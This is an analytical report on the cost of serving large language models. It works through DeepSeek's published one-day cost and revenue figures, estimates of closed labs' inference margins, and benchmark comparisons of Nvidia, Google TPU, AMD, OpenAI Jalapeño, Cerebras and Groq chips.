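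**Newer attention designs.** In the attention step, a model relates each new token to earlier ones, and both the computation and the cache grow with the length of the text. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 store a compressed cache. According to Erdil, this quadruples the arithmetic in the attention step but greatly reduces the data the chip has to fetch. DeepSeek later adopted sparse attention, in which each token looks at only some of the earlier ones. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* lists sparse attention among the methods that lower the cost per token but does not quantify the effect. Kimi K3 uses a new design called KDA, which the investor Tunguz (2026) mentions, also without a figure.

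These gains do not simply multiply. Larger batches and speculative decoding both use idle arithmetic units, so speculative decoding helps less when the batch is already large. Results also depend on how mature the software is. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* reports that AMD's engineers made DeepSeek V4 run more than 100 times faster on AMD chips within 26 days of its release. The software barely worked at first, so the speedup mostly shows that benchmarks from the first week can be very misleading.

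### DeepSeek's costs for one day

DeepSeek published unusually complete figures for the 24 hours to noon on 28 February 2025, Chinese time. DeepSeek's *Day 6*, a post on the code-sharing site GitHub, reports that V3 and R1 together occupied an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that cost 226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072. DeepSeek then worked out what it would have earned by charging R1's list prices for every token:

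| | Tokens (billions) | R1 price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the cache | 342 | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| Other input | 266 | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total | 776 | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own total is $562,027, and the small difference comes from rounding the token counts. Revenue exceeds cost by $474,955, or 545 per cent of the cost. Software companies usually report gross margin instead, which is the same profit divided by revenue, in this case 84.5 per cent.

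The post also reports separate speeds for input and output. A server processed about 73,700 input tokens a second in prefill, including cached ones, or produced about 14,800 output tokens a second in decode. Per chip, that is about 9,200 and 1,850, so the formula gives a cost of roughly 6 cents per million input tokens and 30 cents per million output tokens. At those speeds, the day's tokens would keep 227 servers busy all day. That matches the average number of servers DeepSeek reported using, so the speeds already allow for idle time.

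DeepSeek kept the cost down in two ways. It moved servers to research and training at night, when demand was low. Keeping the daytime peak of 278 servers running around the clock would have cost $106,752, 23 per cent more. It also gave each user only 20 to 22 tokens a second, which means that each decode chip was generating close to 90 answers at once.

DeepSeek said its actual revenue was substantially lower because V3 cost customers much less than R1, the website and app were free, and the company gave automatic discounts at night. The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI* reported that only the API brought in money. DeepSeek would have covered its chip rent by collecting 15.5 per cent of the theoretical revenue, but it did not publish the share it collected. The rent of $2 an hour is also an assumption. At $4 an hour, the theoretical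 margin would be 69 per cent. The calculation leaves out staff, training and the research behind future models.

Taboga cautions that most of DeepSeek's cost figures are its own and that later analyses raised doubts about them. Erdil's model, a rough outside check, gives $1.10 per million tokens for V3 on H100s at the same $2 an hour, but at 116 tokens a second per user, more than five times DeepSeek's actual speed. Cost rises steeply with speed, so 30 cents at 21 tokens a second is believable.

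### Later disclosures, and the report of a halving

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed percentages but no dollar amounts. The company used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite the low-level programs that run on its chips, which helped cut the full cost of serving by 20 per cent. Experiments on the draft model for speculative decoding made token generation over 15 per cent more efficient. OpenAI also wrote that better load balancing, which spreads requests across its machines, "dramatically reduced the cost" of serving, but it gave no figure.

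A day later OpenAI cut the price of its small model, Luna, by 80 per cent and of the mid-sized Terra by 20 per cent, and said it was passing on efficiency gains. The two gains with published figures would lower costs by about 30 per cent if they fully compounded. The rest of Luna's price cut must have come from savings without a published figure or from OpenAI's margin. A lower list price is therefore weak evidence that serving cost fell by the same percentage.

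A few weeks earlier, around the end of June 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half* reported that OpenAI engineers had told colleagues they could more than halve the cost of inference. The report relied on one unnamed person and could not establish how they did it. OpenAI had applied the techniques to people using ChatGPT without an account, and at one point needed only a couple of hundred Nvidia GPUs to serve them. These users get a limited version of ChatGPT and probably account for little of its traffic. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* said it was unclear whether the savings would carry over to the full product. Tunguz left out these qualifications in July when he wrote that OpenAI had cut inference costs by 50 per cent. OpenAI could plausibly have halved costs for one small service, but its published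 figures do not show a halving across its business.

The Decoder also reported that a new open-source method from DeepSeek, which any closed lab can copy, speeds up inference requests by 60 to 85 per cent.

### Estimating the costs of closed models

Outsiders can estimate the cost of serving an open-weight model reasonably well. Patel and colleagues estimated it for Crusoe, a host that sold R1 for $1.35 per million input tokens and $5.40 per million output tokens. Using their own benchmarks, they put Crusoe's costs at no more than $0.226 and $2.955, which gives gross margins of 83 per cent on input and 45 per cent on output. These figures assume no cached input and chips that are always busy. If the chips were busy half the time, output would cost $5.91 per million tokens, more than Crusoe charged.

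The same calculation for a closed model has to replace most of the measurements with guesses.

| Input to the calculation | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, in total and per token | Published | Guesswork or leaks |
| Number format | Known, or the host's choice | Secret |
| Tokens per second per chip | Anyone can measure it | Outsiders see only the speed per user |
| Chip-hour cost | Market rents | Private contracts, sometimes the lab's own chips |
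| Share of time in use | Rarely published | Rarely published |

Erdil's estimate for GPT-4 is $4.53 per million tokens at 61 tokens a second, about four times the figure for V3. It relies on an outside report of GPT-4's design that OpenAI has not confirmed, and assumes H100s at $2 an hour and a draft model the size of Llama 3 8B whose guesses are accepted 80 per cent of the time. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) use DeepSeek's design as a stand-in for OpenAI's in *InferenceMAX*, an earlier SemiAnalysis benchmark, because they think the two are similar in size and structure. If they are wrong, their benchmarks are weak evidence of what OpenAI pays.

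Guesses about the size of current models also vary widely. The forum post *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* puts the largest models of 2026 at 10 trillion parameters and projects 240 trillion for 2028. From these sizes, it calculates that a 2028 model would earn a 70 per cent gross margin at $14 per million input tokens and $70 per million output tokens. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. For the same hardware, that fivefold range implies an equally wide range in hardware cost per agent.

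Another approach estimates costs from company finances, without guessing at the model's design. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* estimates that inference computing for OpenAI's GPT-5 and related products cost about $4 billion, against $6 billion of revenue, a gross margin of around 30 per cent. Estimates for Anthropic are higher and have risen quickly. *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?*, from the venture capital firm Wing, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic's inference margin rose from about 38 to about 70 per cent in a year. Tunguz's *Revenue per megawatt* quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that computing costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and that Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. That would be a margin of 70 to 80 per cent at the peak. Both Anthropic estimates come from SemiAnalysis, so they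 do not corroborate each other.

A company-wide margin combines API customers who pay list prices with subscribers and free users, so it can be low even if the API earns a lot on each token. CodeSOTA's *The subscription giveaway proves the token margin* (2026) argues that API list prices are almost entirely margin. Its main evidence is that a determined user of OpenAI's $200-a-month plan can consume tokens worth about $14,000 at API prices. But a subscription can lose money on its heaviest users and still be profitable if most subscribers use far less. Even at DeepSeek's theoretical margin of 84.5 per cent, serving that user would cost about $2,170 a month, more than ten times the fee. CodeSOTA also simulates serving costs 100,000 times, starting from DeepSeek's 2025 disclosure. The repeated runs reflect uncertainty about the inputs but cannot correct for differences between closed models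 and DeepSeek's.

PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) contends that the lowest prices on the market are below serving cost and that private lenders cover the difference. If so, some of the pressure on closed labs' prices will last only as long as the lending does. DeepSeek's figures show that a provider can charge low prices without losing money, at least if it keeps its chips busy and has users who accept slow responses.

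### Closed labs can use the same techniques

Nearly all of these savings are also available to closed models. Patel and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind all separate prefill from decode and spread experts over many chips, as DeepSeek and the more advanced hosts do. Technical information also flows mostly from open developers to closed labs. In the same week as its cost figures, DeepSeek published its software for moving data between experts, running its compressed attention and balancing the load. A closed lab can adopt all of it and keep its own improvements secret, such as a draft model tuned to its own traffic.

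Large providers also benefit more from the techniques. One of DeepSeek's decode units has 144 chips and, at the disclosed speeds, generates about 12,700 answers at once. A company that downloads a model for its own staff will rarely have that many simultaneous requests, and competing hosts of the same model split its traffic. OpenAI, which says it has a billion active users, can fill many such units. A more efficient way of serving models therefore tends to lower both the hosts' prices and the closed labs' costs, and it favors open weights only where the closed labs cannot copy it.

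## Benchmarks: Nvidia GPUs against Google TPUs and AMD GPUs

Anyone can run an open-weight model on two kinds of chip and count the tokens each produces, a part of the cost formula that outsiders have to guess for closed models. Three organisations publish most of these comparisons. SemiAnalysis runs the InferenceX benchmark, Artificial Analysis tests models and chips commercially, and the industry consortium MLCommons runs MLPerf.

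By early December 2026, Google's Ironwood TPU had cost less than comparable Nvidia GPUs in one restricted test. AMD's MI355X GPU matched Nvidia's chips on some models and was far behind on others. Some of these rankings changed within weeks as engineers improved the software.

### How InferenceX turns speed into cost

SemiAnalysis runs the same open-weight model on many kinds of chip and repeats the tests as the software changes. In each run, it sends a system a fixed number of simultaneous requests and records the tokens per second that each user receives and the total that each chip produces. It repeats the run with more simultaneous requests, which raises the total but slows each user's output. The cost formula converts each run into a cost per million tokens at one speed, and together the runs form a curve of cost against speed.

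SemiAnalysis keeps the best result at each speed, so neighbouring points on a curve may use different techniques, such as speculative decoding or separate chips for prefill. It measures the tokens but estimates the chip-hour cost from price surveys and its own cost model.

The curves of two chips can cross. Suppose each pass through a model takes a fixed time to fetch the weights, plus a little more for every user in the batch. Hypothetical chip X costs $1 an hour and takes 8 milliseconds per pass plus 0.1 milliseconds per user. Chip Y costs $2 an hour and takes 4 milliseconds plus 0.08 per user. To give every user 20 tokens a second, a chip has to finish each pass in 50 milliseconds, so X can serve 420 users at once and Y can serve 575.

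| Tokens per second for each user | Users on X | Users on Y | X, cost per million tokens | Y, cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 420 | 575 | $0.033 | $0.048 |
| 100 | 20 | 75 | $0.139 | $0.074 |
| 200 | none | 12.5 | impossible | $0.222 |

At 20 tokens a second per user, the fixed time spent fetching weights is a small part of each pass, and X is cheaper because it costs half as much per hour. At 100 tokens a second, X spends 8 of the 10 milliseconds in each pass fetching weights and can serve only 20 people at once. It can't give any user more than 125 tokens a second, because the fetch alone takes 8 milliseconds.

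### Google's Ironwood against the B200 and B300

In September 2026, *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reported the first outside inference tests of Google's Ironwood TPU. The tests used Qwen3.5, Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter open-weight model, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. All three chips used 8-bit numbers, handled prefill and decode together, and did not use speculative decoding.

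| Tokens per second for each user | Ironwood | Nvidia B200 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $0.036 | $0.054 | $0.070 |
| 100 | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |

The figures are costs per million tokens, counting input and output together. SemiAnalysis gives the second row directly. For the first row, at 20 tokens a second, it reports that Ironwood produced 50.4 per cent more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96.0 per cent more than the B300. The dollar amounts in that row are calculated from those ratios, the measured throughput and the customer's cost of about $1.21 an hour for Ironwood. The same data imply costs of $1.73 an hour for the B200 and $2.26 for the B300.

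Ironwood produced 50 per cent more tokens per dollar than the B200 at 20 tokens a second per user, but only 23 per cent more at 100. At the slower speed, each Ironwood chip produced 5 per cent more tokens than a B200. At the faster speed, the costs imply that it produced about 14 per cent fewer, so its advantage there came entirely from a lower hourly cost. Ironwood users also waited longer for a response to begin at the slower speed, an average of 5.41 seconds against 3.75 on the B200 and 2.40 on the B300. When Ibarra and colleagues compared the chips by the time to finish a whole response, Ironwood was 8 per cent cheaper than the B200 at a median of 20 seconds, but the B200 was cheaper at around 30.

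The result is therefore sensitive to the assumed chip-hour costs. At 100 tokens a second, Ironwood stays ahead of the B200 only if an hour of it costs at least 14 per cent less. SemiAnalysis' estimates put it 30 per cent lower, but they are for a large company that buys the chips. A company that rents them also pays the cloud provider's margin, which can differ between TPUs and GPUs. At hypothetical rental prices of $2.00 an hour for Ironwood and $2.40 for the B200, the lead at 100 tokens a second would fall to about 3 per cent. The estimates also change over time. At SemiAnalysis' August 2025 figure of $1.95 for the B200, Ironwood's lead at 20 tokens a second would be about 70 per cent.

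The restriction to 8-bit numbers matters more. Nvidia's chips can calculate directly in 4 bits and Ironwood can't, and Ibarra and colleagues accept that Nvidia keeps the lead when its chips use 4-bit numbers. They defend the 8-bit comparison by arguing that 4-bit numbers reduce quality somewhat. The choice is very different for a buyer who accepts that loss. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs*, which tracks the latest results, listed the B200 at $0.044 per million tokens in November, for the same model, prompt length and speed but with 4-bit numbers. If the page counts tokens the same way as the September test, that is a fifth of the B200's 8-bit cost in September and a quarter of Ironwood's. Some of the fall probably comes from speculative decoding, which SemiAnalysis left out of the September test. Google was still adding it to the software that outside customers use.

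Google was also still adding support for running prefill and decode separately for outside customers. Using that technique, Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 rack produced about 30 per cent more tokens per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times and roughly matched it at short and long ones. Ibarra and colleagues used Google's internal cost for Ironwood in this comparison, so Ironwood would probably compare less well for an outside customer. They expect the gap to close within months and Google's next inference chip, the TPU 8i, which does have a 4-bit mode, to compete with Nvidia's newest rack.

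Qwen3.5 may also suit Ironwood better than an average open model does. Ironwood multiplies numbers on a grid of 256 by 256 cells, and its software fills any unused cells with zeros. A model whose attention step works on blocks 64 numbers wide, as OpenAI's gpt-oss does, can use at most a quarter of the grid in that step. The same block width has almost no effect on a GPU's performance. Some models therefore need only a few weeks of tuning to run well on TPUs, while others need new low-level programs first. Ibarra and colleagues call it rational for Google to begin with models that suit the hardware. Google's engineers had spent hundreds of hours on the Qwen3.5 entry.

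SemiAnalysis described the September figures as a preview, and the software behind them was in private testing. In *The Iron(wood) Throne*, published in November, Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) moved on to Kimi K3, Muse Spark Open and GLM 5.3, and covered a counter-submission from Nvidia. They call Google's software a viable alternative to CUDA, which matters for labs that already buy TPUs, such as Anthropic.

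### Replaying real coding sessions

Benchmarks with fixed-length prompts leave out most of what makes agents expensive to serve, because the system must store each session's growing cache, find it again and move it between memories. AgentX, which SemiAnalysis added to InferenceX in August 2026, replays the 393 recorded Claude Code sessions, which have very long prompts and a median answer of 444 tokens.

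*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes how the benchmark was built. SemiAnalysis recorded about $3 million worth of its staff's traffic to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. To hide what the staff had written, the team cut every prompt into blocks of 64 tokens and replaced each block with a code. Prompts that begin with the same text get the same codes for that text. During a test, the replay program fills the blocks with synthetic text that repeats in the same places, so a server can reuse its cache as it would with the real prompts. The program also reproduces the pauses while an agent uses its tools, which had a median of 3.84 seconds, and the subagents that 44 per cent of the sessions launched. Each run lasts an hour after a warm-up.

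Synthetic text would distort speculative decoding because a draft model guesses it unusually well or badly, so SemiAnalysis fixes the share of accepted guesses at an average measured on coding work. The traffic still comes from one research firm's staff, mostly through one company's agent, and another agent would produce a different mix of long and short prompts.

Quilici and colleagues compared AMD's MI355X with Nvidia's B200, B300 and rack systems on several models. Two widely used open-source programs, vLLM and SGLang, run models on either company's chips. AMD also has its own serving program, ATOM, and Nvidia has TensorRT-LLM.

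| Model | Software | Finding, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | SGLang on both | Nvidia up to 5 times cheaper per token at 150 tokens a second |
| GLM 5.3 | ATOM against SGLang and TensorRT-LLM | AMD cheaper than the GB300 rack on part of the range |
| Qwen3.5 | SGLang on both | Nvidia more than 20 times better at 90 tokens a second |
| Kimi K3 | ATOM against vLLM | AMD cheaper than the GB300 rack for responses taking 40 to 60 seconds |
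| DeepSeek V4 Pro | SGLang against vLLM | AMD level with the B200 until 21 August, then behind |

SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* illustrates the fivefold gap at 150 tokens a second by pointing out that AMD's chips would have cost more per token than Nvidia's even if AMD had given them away. For example, if an hour of either company's chip costs $2, including $0.50 for power and buildings, and the Nvidia chip produces five times as many tokens, the AMD buyer needs five chip-hours to match one of Nvidia's. Even with free chips, power and buildings for those five hours cost $2.50, against $2 for the Nvidia hour.

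AMD's better result on the same model should be read with some care, because SemiAnalysis plotted it against an experimental measure of speed, which divides the number of output tokens by the total time from sending a request to receiving the last token. A 444-token answer that arrives at 150 tokens a second scores about 112 tokens a second if the first token takes one second to appear, and about 56 if it takes five. For agents, which mostly receive short answers, a long wait at the start can outweigh fast output afterwards. Quilici and colleagues concede that the measure penalises that wait heavily and misses some of the benefit of separating prefill and decode.

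Few buyers would get the ATOM result. Quilici and colleagues say most AI labs in China and the West do not want to use ATOM in production because it lacks many features. The one exception they name is a small advertising unit at Alibaba. They urge AMD to move its improvements into vLLM and SGLang.

### Software and silicon

The same MI355X lost badly on GLM 5.3 with one program and won part of the range with another, so the chip can't account for the whole gap. AMD's engineers first built ATOM for single questions with short prompts. On recorded agent traffic, it found cached text that matched new requests but discarded nine in ten matches because it hadn't kept a small piece of data needed to resume from them. One software fix raised the share of input that ATOM reused on the same traffic from 5.6 to 96.45 per cent.

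Software improvements also help Nvidia's chips. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, AMD matched the B200 running vLLM on cost until August, when engineers at Nvidia and Inferact, a company that develops vLLM, improved the program. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* describes the competition as close and unsettled, although the B300, and the B200 running SGLang, were ahead of AMD before and after the improvement.

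The tracking page shows how much such work can change a ranking in about a month. The table lists the page's costs for GLM 5.3 on AgentX at 100 tokens a second, with the October column calculated from the percentage changes on the page.

| Chip | Early October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | about $0.026 | $0.028 |
| Nvidia B200 | about $0.062 | $0.029 |
| Nvidia B300 | about $0.038 | $0.030 |

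In October AMD's chip served GLM 5.3 for less than half the B200's cost. By November all three chips were within 7 per cent of one another, a difference too small to rank them, since AMD's own figure changed by as much between two runs. The fivefold gap in August was measured at 150 tokens a second, so the two results don't contradict each other, but either would have helped a buyer little in predicting the other. On the smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the same page listed the MI355X at $0.003 and the B300 at $0.001.

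Some differences come from the hardware. Kimi K3 needs about 1,490 gigabytes of memory in a common 4-bit format, and a server with eight B200s has 1,440, so the model has to span two servers. The MI355X has 50% more memory than the B200 and easily beat it on this model. Even here, software widened the gap beyond what the hardware alone would have caused, because until shortly before the August report vLLM could not combine speculative decoding with the usual way of splitting the model across servers.

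Comparisons between chip generations have a similar problem. Nvidia's older H100 and H200 chips do badly on Kimi K3, and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes part of this to nobody having written the programs they would need. Engineers tune new models for new chips first, so when a chart shows a new chip far ahead of an old one, part of the gap comes from that tuning.

### AgentPerf and MLPerf

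*First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tests the same hardware by a different measure, the number of coding agents a system can serve at once while meeting a set standard. The test doubles the number of agents until the system misses a target, then searches for the exact limit. It sets three standards for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The loosest requires 20 tokens a second and a first token within 10 seconds, and the strictest requires 180 tokens a second and a first token within 3 seconds. Artificial Analysis keeps the test sessions private so that vendors can't tune their systems to them, and checks that faster settings don't make the answers worse.

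Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, led the benchmark's first results in June 2026, and full racks served more agents per megawatt than single servers. But Nvidia had tuned the B300 and GB300 entries, while Artificial Analysis' staff had set up AMD's MI355X. The firm cautioned that AMD's chip may therefore have more room to improve, and expected large gains soon. The benchmark mainly measures agents per megawatt, counting only the power that the accelerators draw. It does not yet measure cost, so an efficient but expensive chip could lead the ranking and still produce more expensive tokens.

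MLPerf Inference is the oldest of these benchmarks and has the widest industry backing. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) describes it as an open-source, peer-reviewed suite that measures how quickly systems run models. Companies choose which tests to enter and how many chips to use. After the April 2026 round, The Decoder judged the entries from Nvidia, AMD and Intel only partly comparable because each had picked different systems, models and scenarios. Google did not enter Ironwood in that round, and AMD did not enter the DeepSeek R1 test, according to Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*.

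AMD came first on the DeepSeek R1 test in the September round, with a cluster of 512 MI355X chips. Nvidia's Blackwell entries had 288, so AMD's win may be due as much to the size of the cluster as to the chip. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a Hungarian report on the round, adds that Nvidia's GB300 led on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open models, in both the 8-chip and the 72-chip class. AMD was faster than the GB200 on the much older Llama 2 70B. Software changes alone had made some of Nvidia's results up to 1.6 times faster since April.

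MLPerf doesn't report cost, and neither of this year's rounds shows which company's chip produces tokens most cheaply. But it gives outsiders figures that competitors have had a chance to check, unlike those in vendors' own charts.

### Vera Rubin and the moving target

Any lead over Blackwell will be brief, since Nvidia has begun to deliver Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin. In July 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave published early results from a pre-production Rubin rack running DeepSeek R1. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) had not verified these results, but in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* they combined them with their own estimates of each chip's hourly cost to its owner: $3.57 for Rubin, $2.36 for the GB300 and $1.84 for the GB200.

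They summarise the result as five times the performance per dollar of a GB200 rack today. Their detailed comparison is less dramatic.

| Tokens per second for each user | Rubin's cost advantage over the GB200 with 2025 software | Over the GB200 in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | a little over 2 times | about 1.5 times |
| 150 | nearly 8 times | between 1.5 and 3 times |
| 200 | 5 times | 3 times |
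| 300 | GB200 cannot reach this speed | GB200 cannot reach this speed |

The fivefold figure holds at 200 tokens a second against year-old software, and at 300 against the GB300, which can serve very few users at that speed. In July, at ordinary speeds, Rubin was about a third cheaper per token than the GB200. Judging by the gap between the two columns, software had meanwhile cut the GB200's cost per token at 200 tokens a second by a factor of roughly 1.7.

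Later results look far larger, and nearly all of them come from Nvidia. Nvidia (2026) reports that its Rubin system produced more than ten times as many tokens per kilowatt as the GB300 when running Kimi K3 at 50 tokens a second. The test was MLPerf Endpoints, a new MLCommons benchmark that runs agent tasks through an API. Differences in how the two systems were run explain much of the gap. The Rubin system answered 1,024 requests at once on 32 chips, while the GB300 system answered 48 requests on 48 chips, one per chip, and so got almost no benefit from batching. The GB300 system also ran at 56 tokens a second, slightly faster than the test required, and a slower setting might have increased its output. MLCommons had verified the GB300 figures in November but had not yet verified the Rubin ones.

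Nvidia has also run AgentX itself. In preview results that SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed, it reports that Rubin produced up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 at 160 tokens a second on DeepSeek V4 Pro. This comparison is again at a single speed. The September MLPerf round showed a more modest gain, with a 72-chip Rubin system 95 per cent faster than the GB300. At SemiAnalysis' hourly costs, and assuming equal numbers of chips, that would mean about 29 per cent more tokens per dollar.

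AMD makes a similar claim for its new chip, the MI455X. In November it reported that the chip produced 21,333 tokens a second on DeepSeek R1, up to 30 per cent more than Nvidia's published figure for Rubin, and that its rack gives up to 30 per cent more tokens per dollar (Hart, 2026, *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar*). The speed comes from MLPerf's offline test, which sets no limit on how long a user waits. Chips with a lot of memory do best in that kind of test, and the MI455X has 432 gigabytes against Rubin's 288. SemiAnalysis planned to test the MI455X by the end of the year. Until SemiAnalysis or another outsider has tested it, AMD's figure is about as informative as Nvidia's thirtyfold one.

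In the 8-bit test, Ironwood produced 23 to 50 per cent more tokens per dollar than the B200. Rubin's gain over the GB200 at the same speeds was at least as large. The two comparisons use different models and can't be combined exactly, but they suggest that a rival chip has to arrive at about the same time as Nvidia's equivalent to stay cheaper, and that the case for Google's chips now depends on the TPU 8i.

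### Applying the results to closed labs

All of these tests run open-weight models, because nobody outside a closed lab can load its models onto a test machine. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3 as a stand-in for Anthropic's largest models, which they believe are about the same size, though Anthropic has not published their sizes. The tests also keep the load steady, whereas a real service has quiet hours.

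A closed lab could plausibly do better on non-Nvidia chips than the public results suggest. It can choose a new model's dimensions to fill a TPU's grid, which a host that downloads someone else's model can't do. It can also write its own low-level programs instead of waiting for vLLM to support a chip. Google has for years separated prefill from decode when serving Gemini on TPUs, a feature outside customers were still waiting for in September 2026. Google therefore has the best evidence on what its TPUs cost it.

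Hosts and ordinary companies mostly depend on the open-source programs, so the public results describe their position much better. As of September, the teams behind vLLM and SGLang concentrated on Nvidia's chips when a new open model came out. AMD chips had passable support on the first day, and TPUs were not yet included in first-day support. Demand for a popular new model is often highest in its first weeks, so a host that wants to sell it then has a strong reason to own Nvidia chips, even if another chip would be cheaper three months later. During those weeks, the savings from rival chips go mainly to the few companies with enough engineers to adapt the software themselves, including the closed labs. These comparisons do not cover Amazon's Trainium, Huawei's Ascend or the chips of Cerebras and Groq.

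## Trainium, wafer-scale, Groq and Huawei chips: vendor claims and real deployments

InferenceX covers only some of the chips that compete with Nvidia's. In late November 2026, SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* listed chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, which designed its Jalapeño chip for its own use. It listed none from Amazon, Huawei, Cerebras or Groq, although in February Patel and colleagues had planned to add Amazon's Trainium3 that year.

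Evidence on Trainium, wafer-scale, Groq and Huawei chips comes from vendors' own figures, speed tests of hosted services and companies that use the chips in production. Production use shows that a chip works and speed tests show how fast it is, but showing that it is cheaper requires measuring its total output at a given speed and knowing its hourly cost. Outsiders seldom have both numbers.

| Chip | In production, early December 2026 | Fast for one user | Cheaper per token than Nvidia's |
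|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño | Planned to start by the end of 2026 | Yes, in OpenAI's lab | About level with Rubin, on SemiAnalysis' estimate |
| Cerebras | Yes | Yes, in an outside test | Unknown |
| Groq | Yes | Probably, judging by the design | Unknown |
| Trainium3 | Yes | Amazon compares it only with Trainium2 | Unknown |
| Ascend 950DT | Yes, at DeepSeek | Close to Nvidia's under light load | Probably in China, at Chinese prices |

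### OpenAI's Jalapeño and other in-house chips

OpenAI designed Jalapeño, an inference-only chip, with Broadcom. Like a GPU, it keeps the model in memory stacks beside the processor, but each group of cores has its own nearby portion of that memory. This shortens the delays that slow a GPU down when batches are small.

Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, describe InferenceX runs they watched in OpenAI's lab in August. Running DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt than Nvidia's Rubin had in July. Output per dollar was about the same, although Rubin used speculative decoding and Jalapeño did not. Shan and colleagues estimate that speculative decoding cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five, so Jalapeño could well pull ahead on output per dollar if it used it too.

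They also give reasons for caution. OpenAI supplied the numbers, and SemiAnalysis did not run its full suite. The tests used older models and fixed-length prompts of about 8,000 tokens, and did not include recorded agent sessions. Nvidia was already shipping Rubin, while OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño and expected most production near the end of 2027.

The comparison also depends on whether output is measured per watt or per chip. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems at peak output. On Kimi K2.5, it gives 18,195 tokens a second per kilowatt for Jalapeño and 11,862 for the GB300. But OpenAI divides by each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for the GB300. Per chip, Jalapeño produces about 12,700 tokens a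 second and the GB300 about 16,600. Jalapeño is therefore cheaper at peak output on this model only if an hour of it costs at least 23 per cent less. It probably does, because Broadcom's margin is lower than Nvidia's. Shan and colleagues say that data-centre power limits OpenAI more than money does, which is a good reason for it to measure output per watt.

OpenAI also used its own models to write Jalapeño's low-level programs. The team used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get three open-weight models running at high speed within two months, though none was in the original production plan. Shan and colleagues' conclusion that CUDA's advantage is "potentially dead" seems premature, because OpenAI has specialist engineers and access to unreleased models, and anyone can use the same kind of agent to improve programs for Nvidia's chips.

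Microsoft and Meta design their own accelerators, called Maia and MTIA. Shan and colleagues say neither programme has yet succeeded, although both are much older than OpenAI's. This suggests that avoiding Nvidia's margin is not enough to make a chip worth using.

### Memory on the chip: fast output, many chips

Cerebras and Groq chips store a model's weights in SRAM, a type of memory on the processor. SRAM is much faster to read than the memory stacks beside a GPU, but each byte takes up far more silicon.

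Most chipmakers cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips, but Cerebras keeps the wafer whole as a single processor. According to the news site AlgeriaTech, its current processor measures 46,255 square millimetres and has 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of SRAM. Epoch AI puts the largest practical size for an ordinary chip at about 850 square millimetres, so the Cerebras processor is about 54 times as large by area. Groq links many chips of ordinary size. Its software fixes the timing of each operation in advance, so parts of the chip do not compete for a shared connection.

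Cerebras's wafer-scale chip and Groq's chip are both designed to reduce the memory bottleneck in decode by storing model weights in SRAM. Cerebras reports 7,000 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's H100. Reading weights from SRAM is fast enough that a provider can run small batches and give each user very fast output.

The drawback is memory capacity. A trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 gigabytes at 8-bit precision, and the table shows how many chips are needed just to store it.

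| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Groq, first generation | 0.23 GB | 4,348 |
| Cerebras wafer | 44 GB | 23 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 8 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 144 GB | 7 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 192 GB | 6 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 288 GB | 4 |

The Nvidia sizes come from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX*, the Ascend size from Epoch AI, the Trainium3 size from Introl's *Amazon's Trainium3 throws down the gauntlet in the AI chip wars*, and the Groq figure from the company's specification for its first chip. At 4-bit precision, the counts halve to 12 wafers and two GB300s. AlgeriaTech's claim that an entire model fits on one Cerebras wafer is true of small models, such as the smaller gpt-oss, but not of the strongest open-weight ones.

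Needing many chips does not by itself make tokens expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that a wafer costs $50 an hour, so 23 wafers cost $1,150 an hour. One user receiving 1,000 tokens a second gets 3.6 million tokens an hour, at $319 per million. If the same wafers serve 200 such users at once, the cost falls to $1.60 per million. The cost per token therefore depends on the number of users per wafer, which a speed test does not measure.

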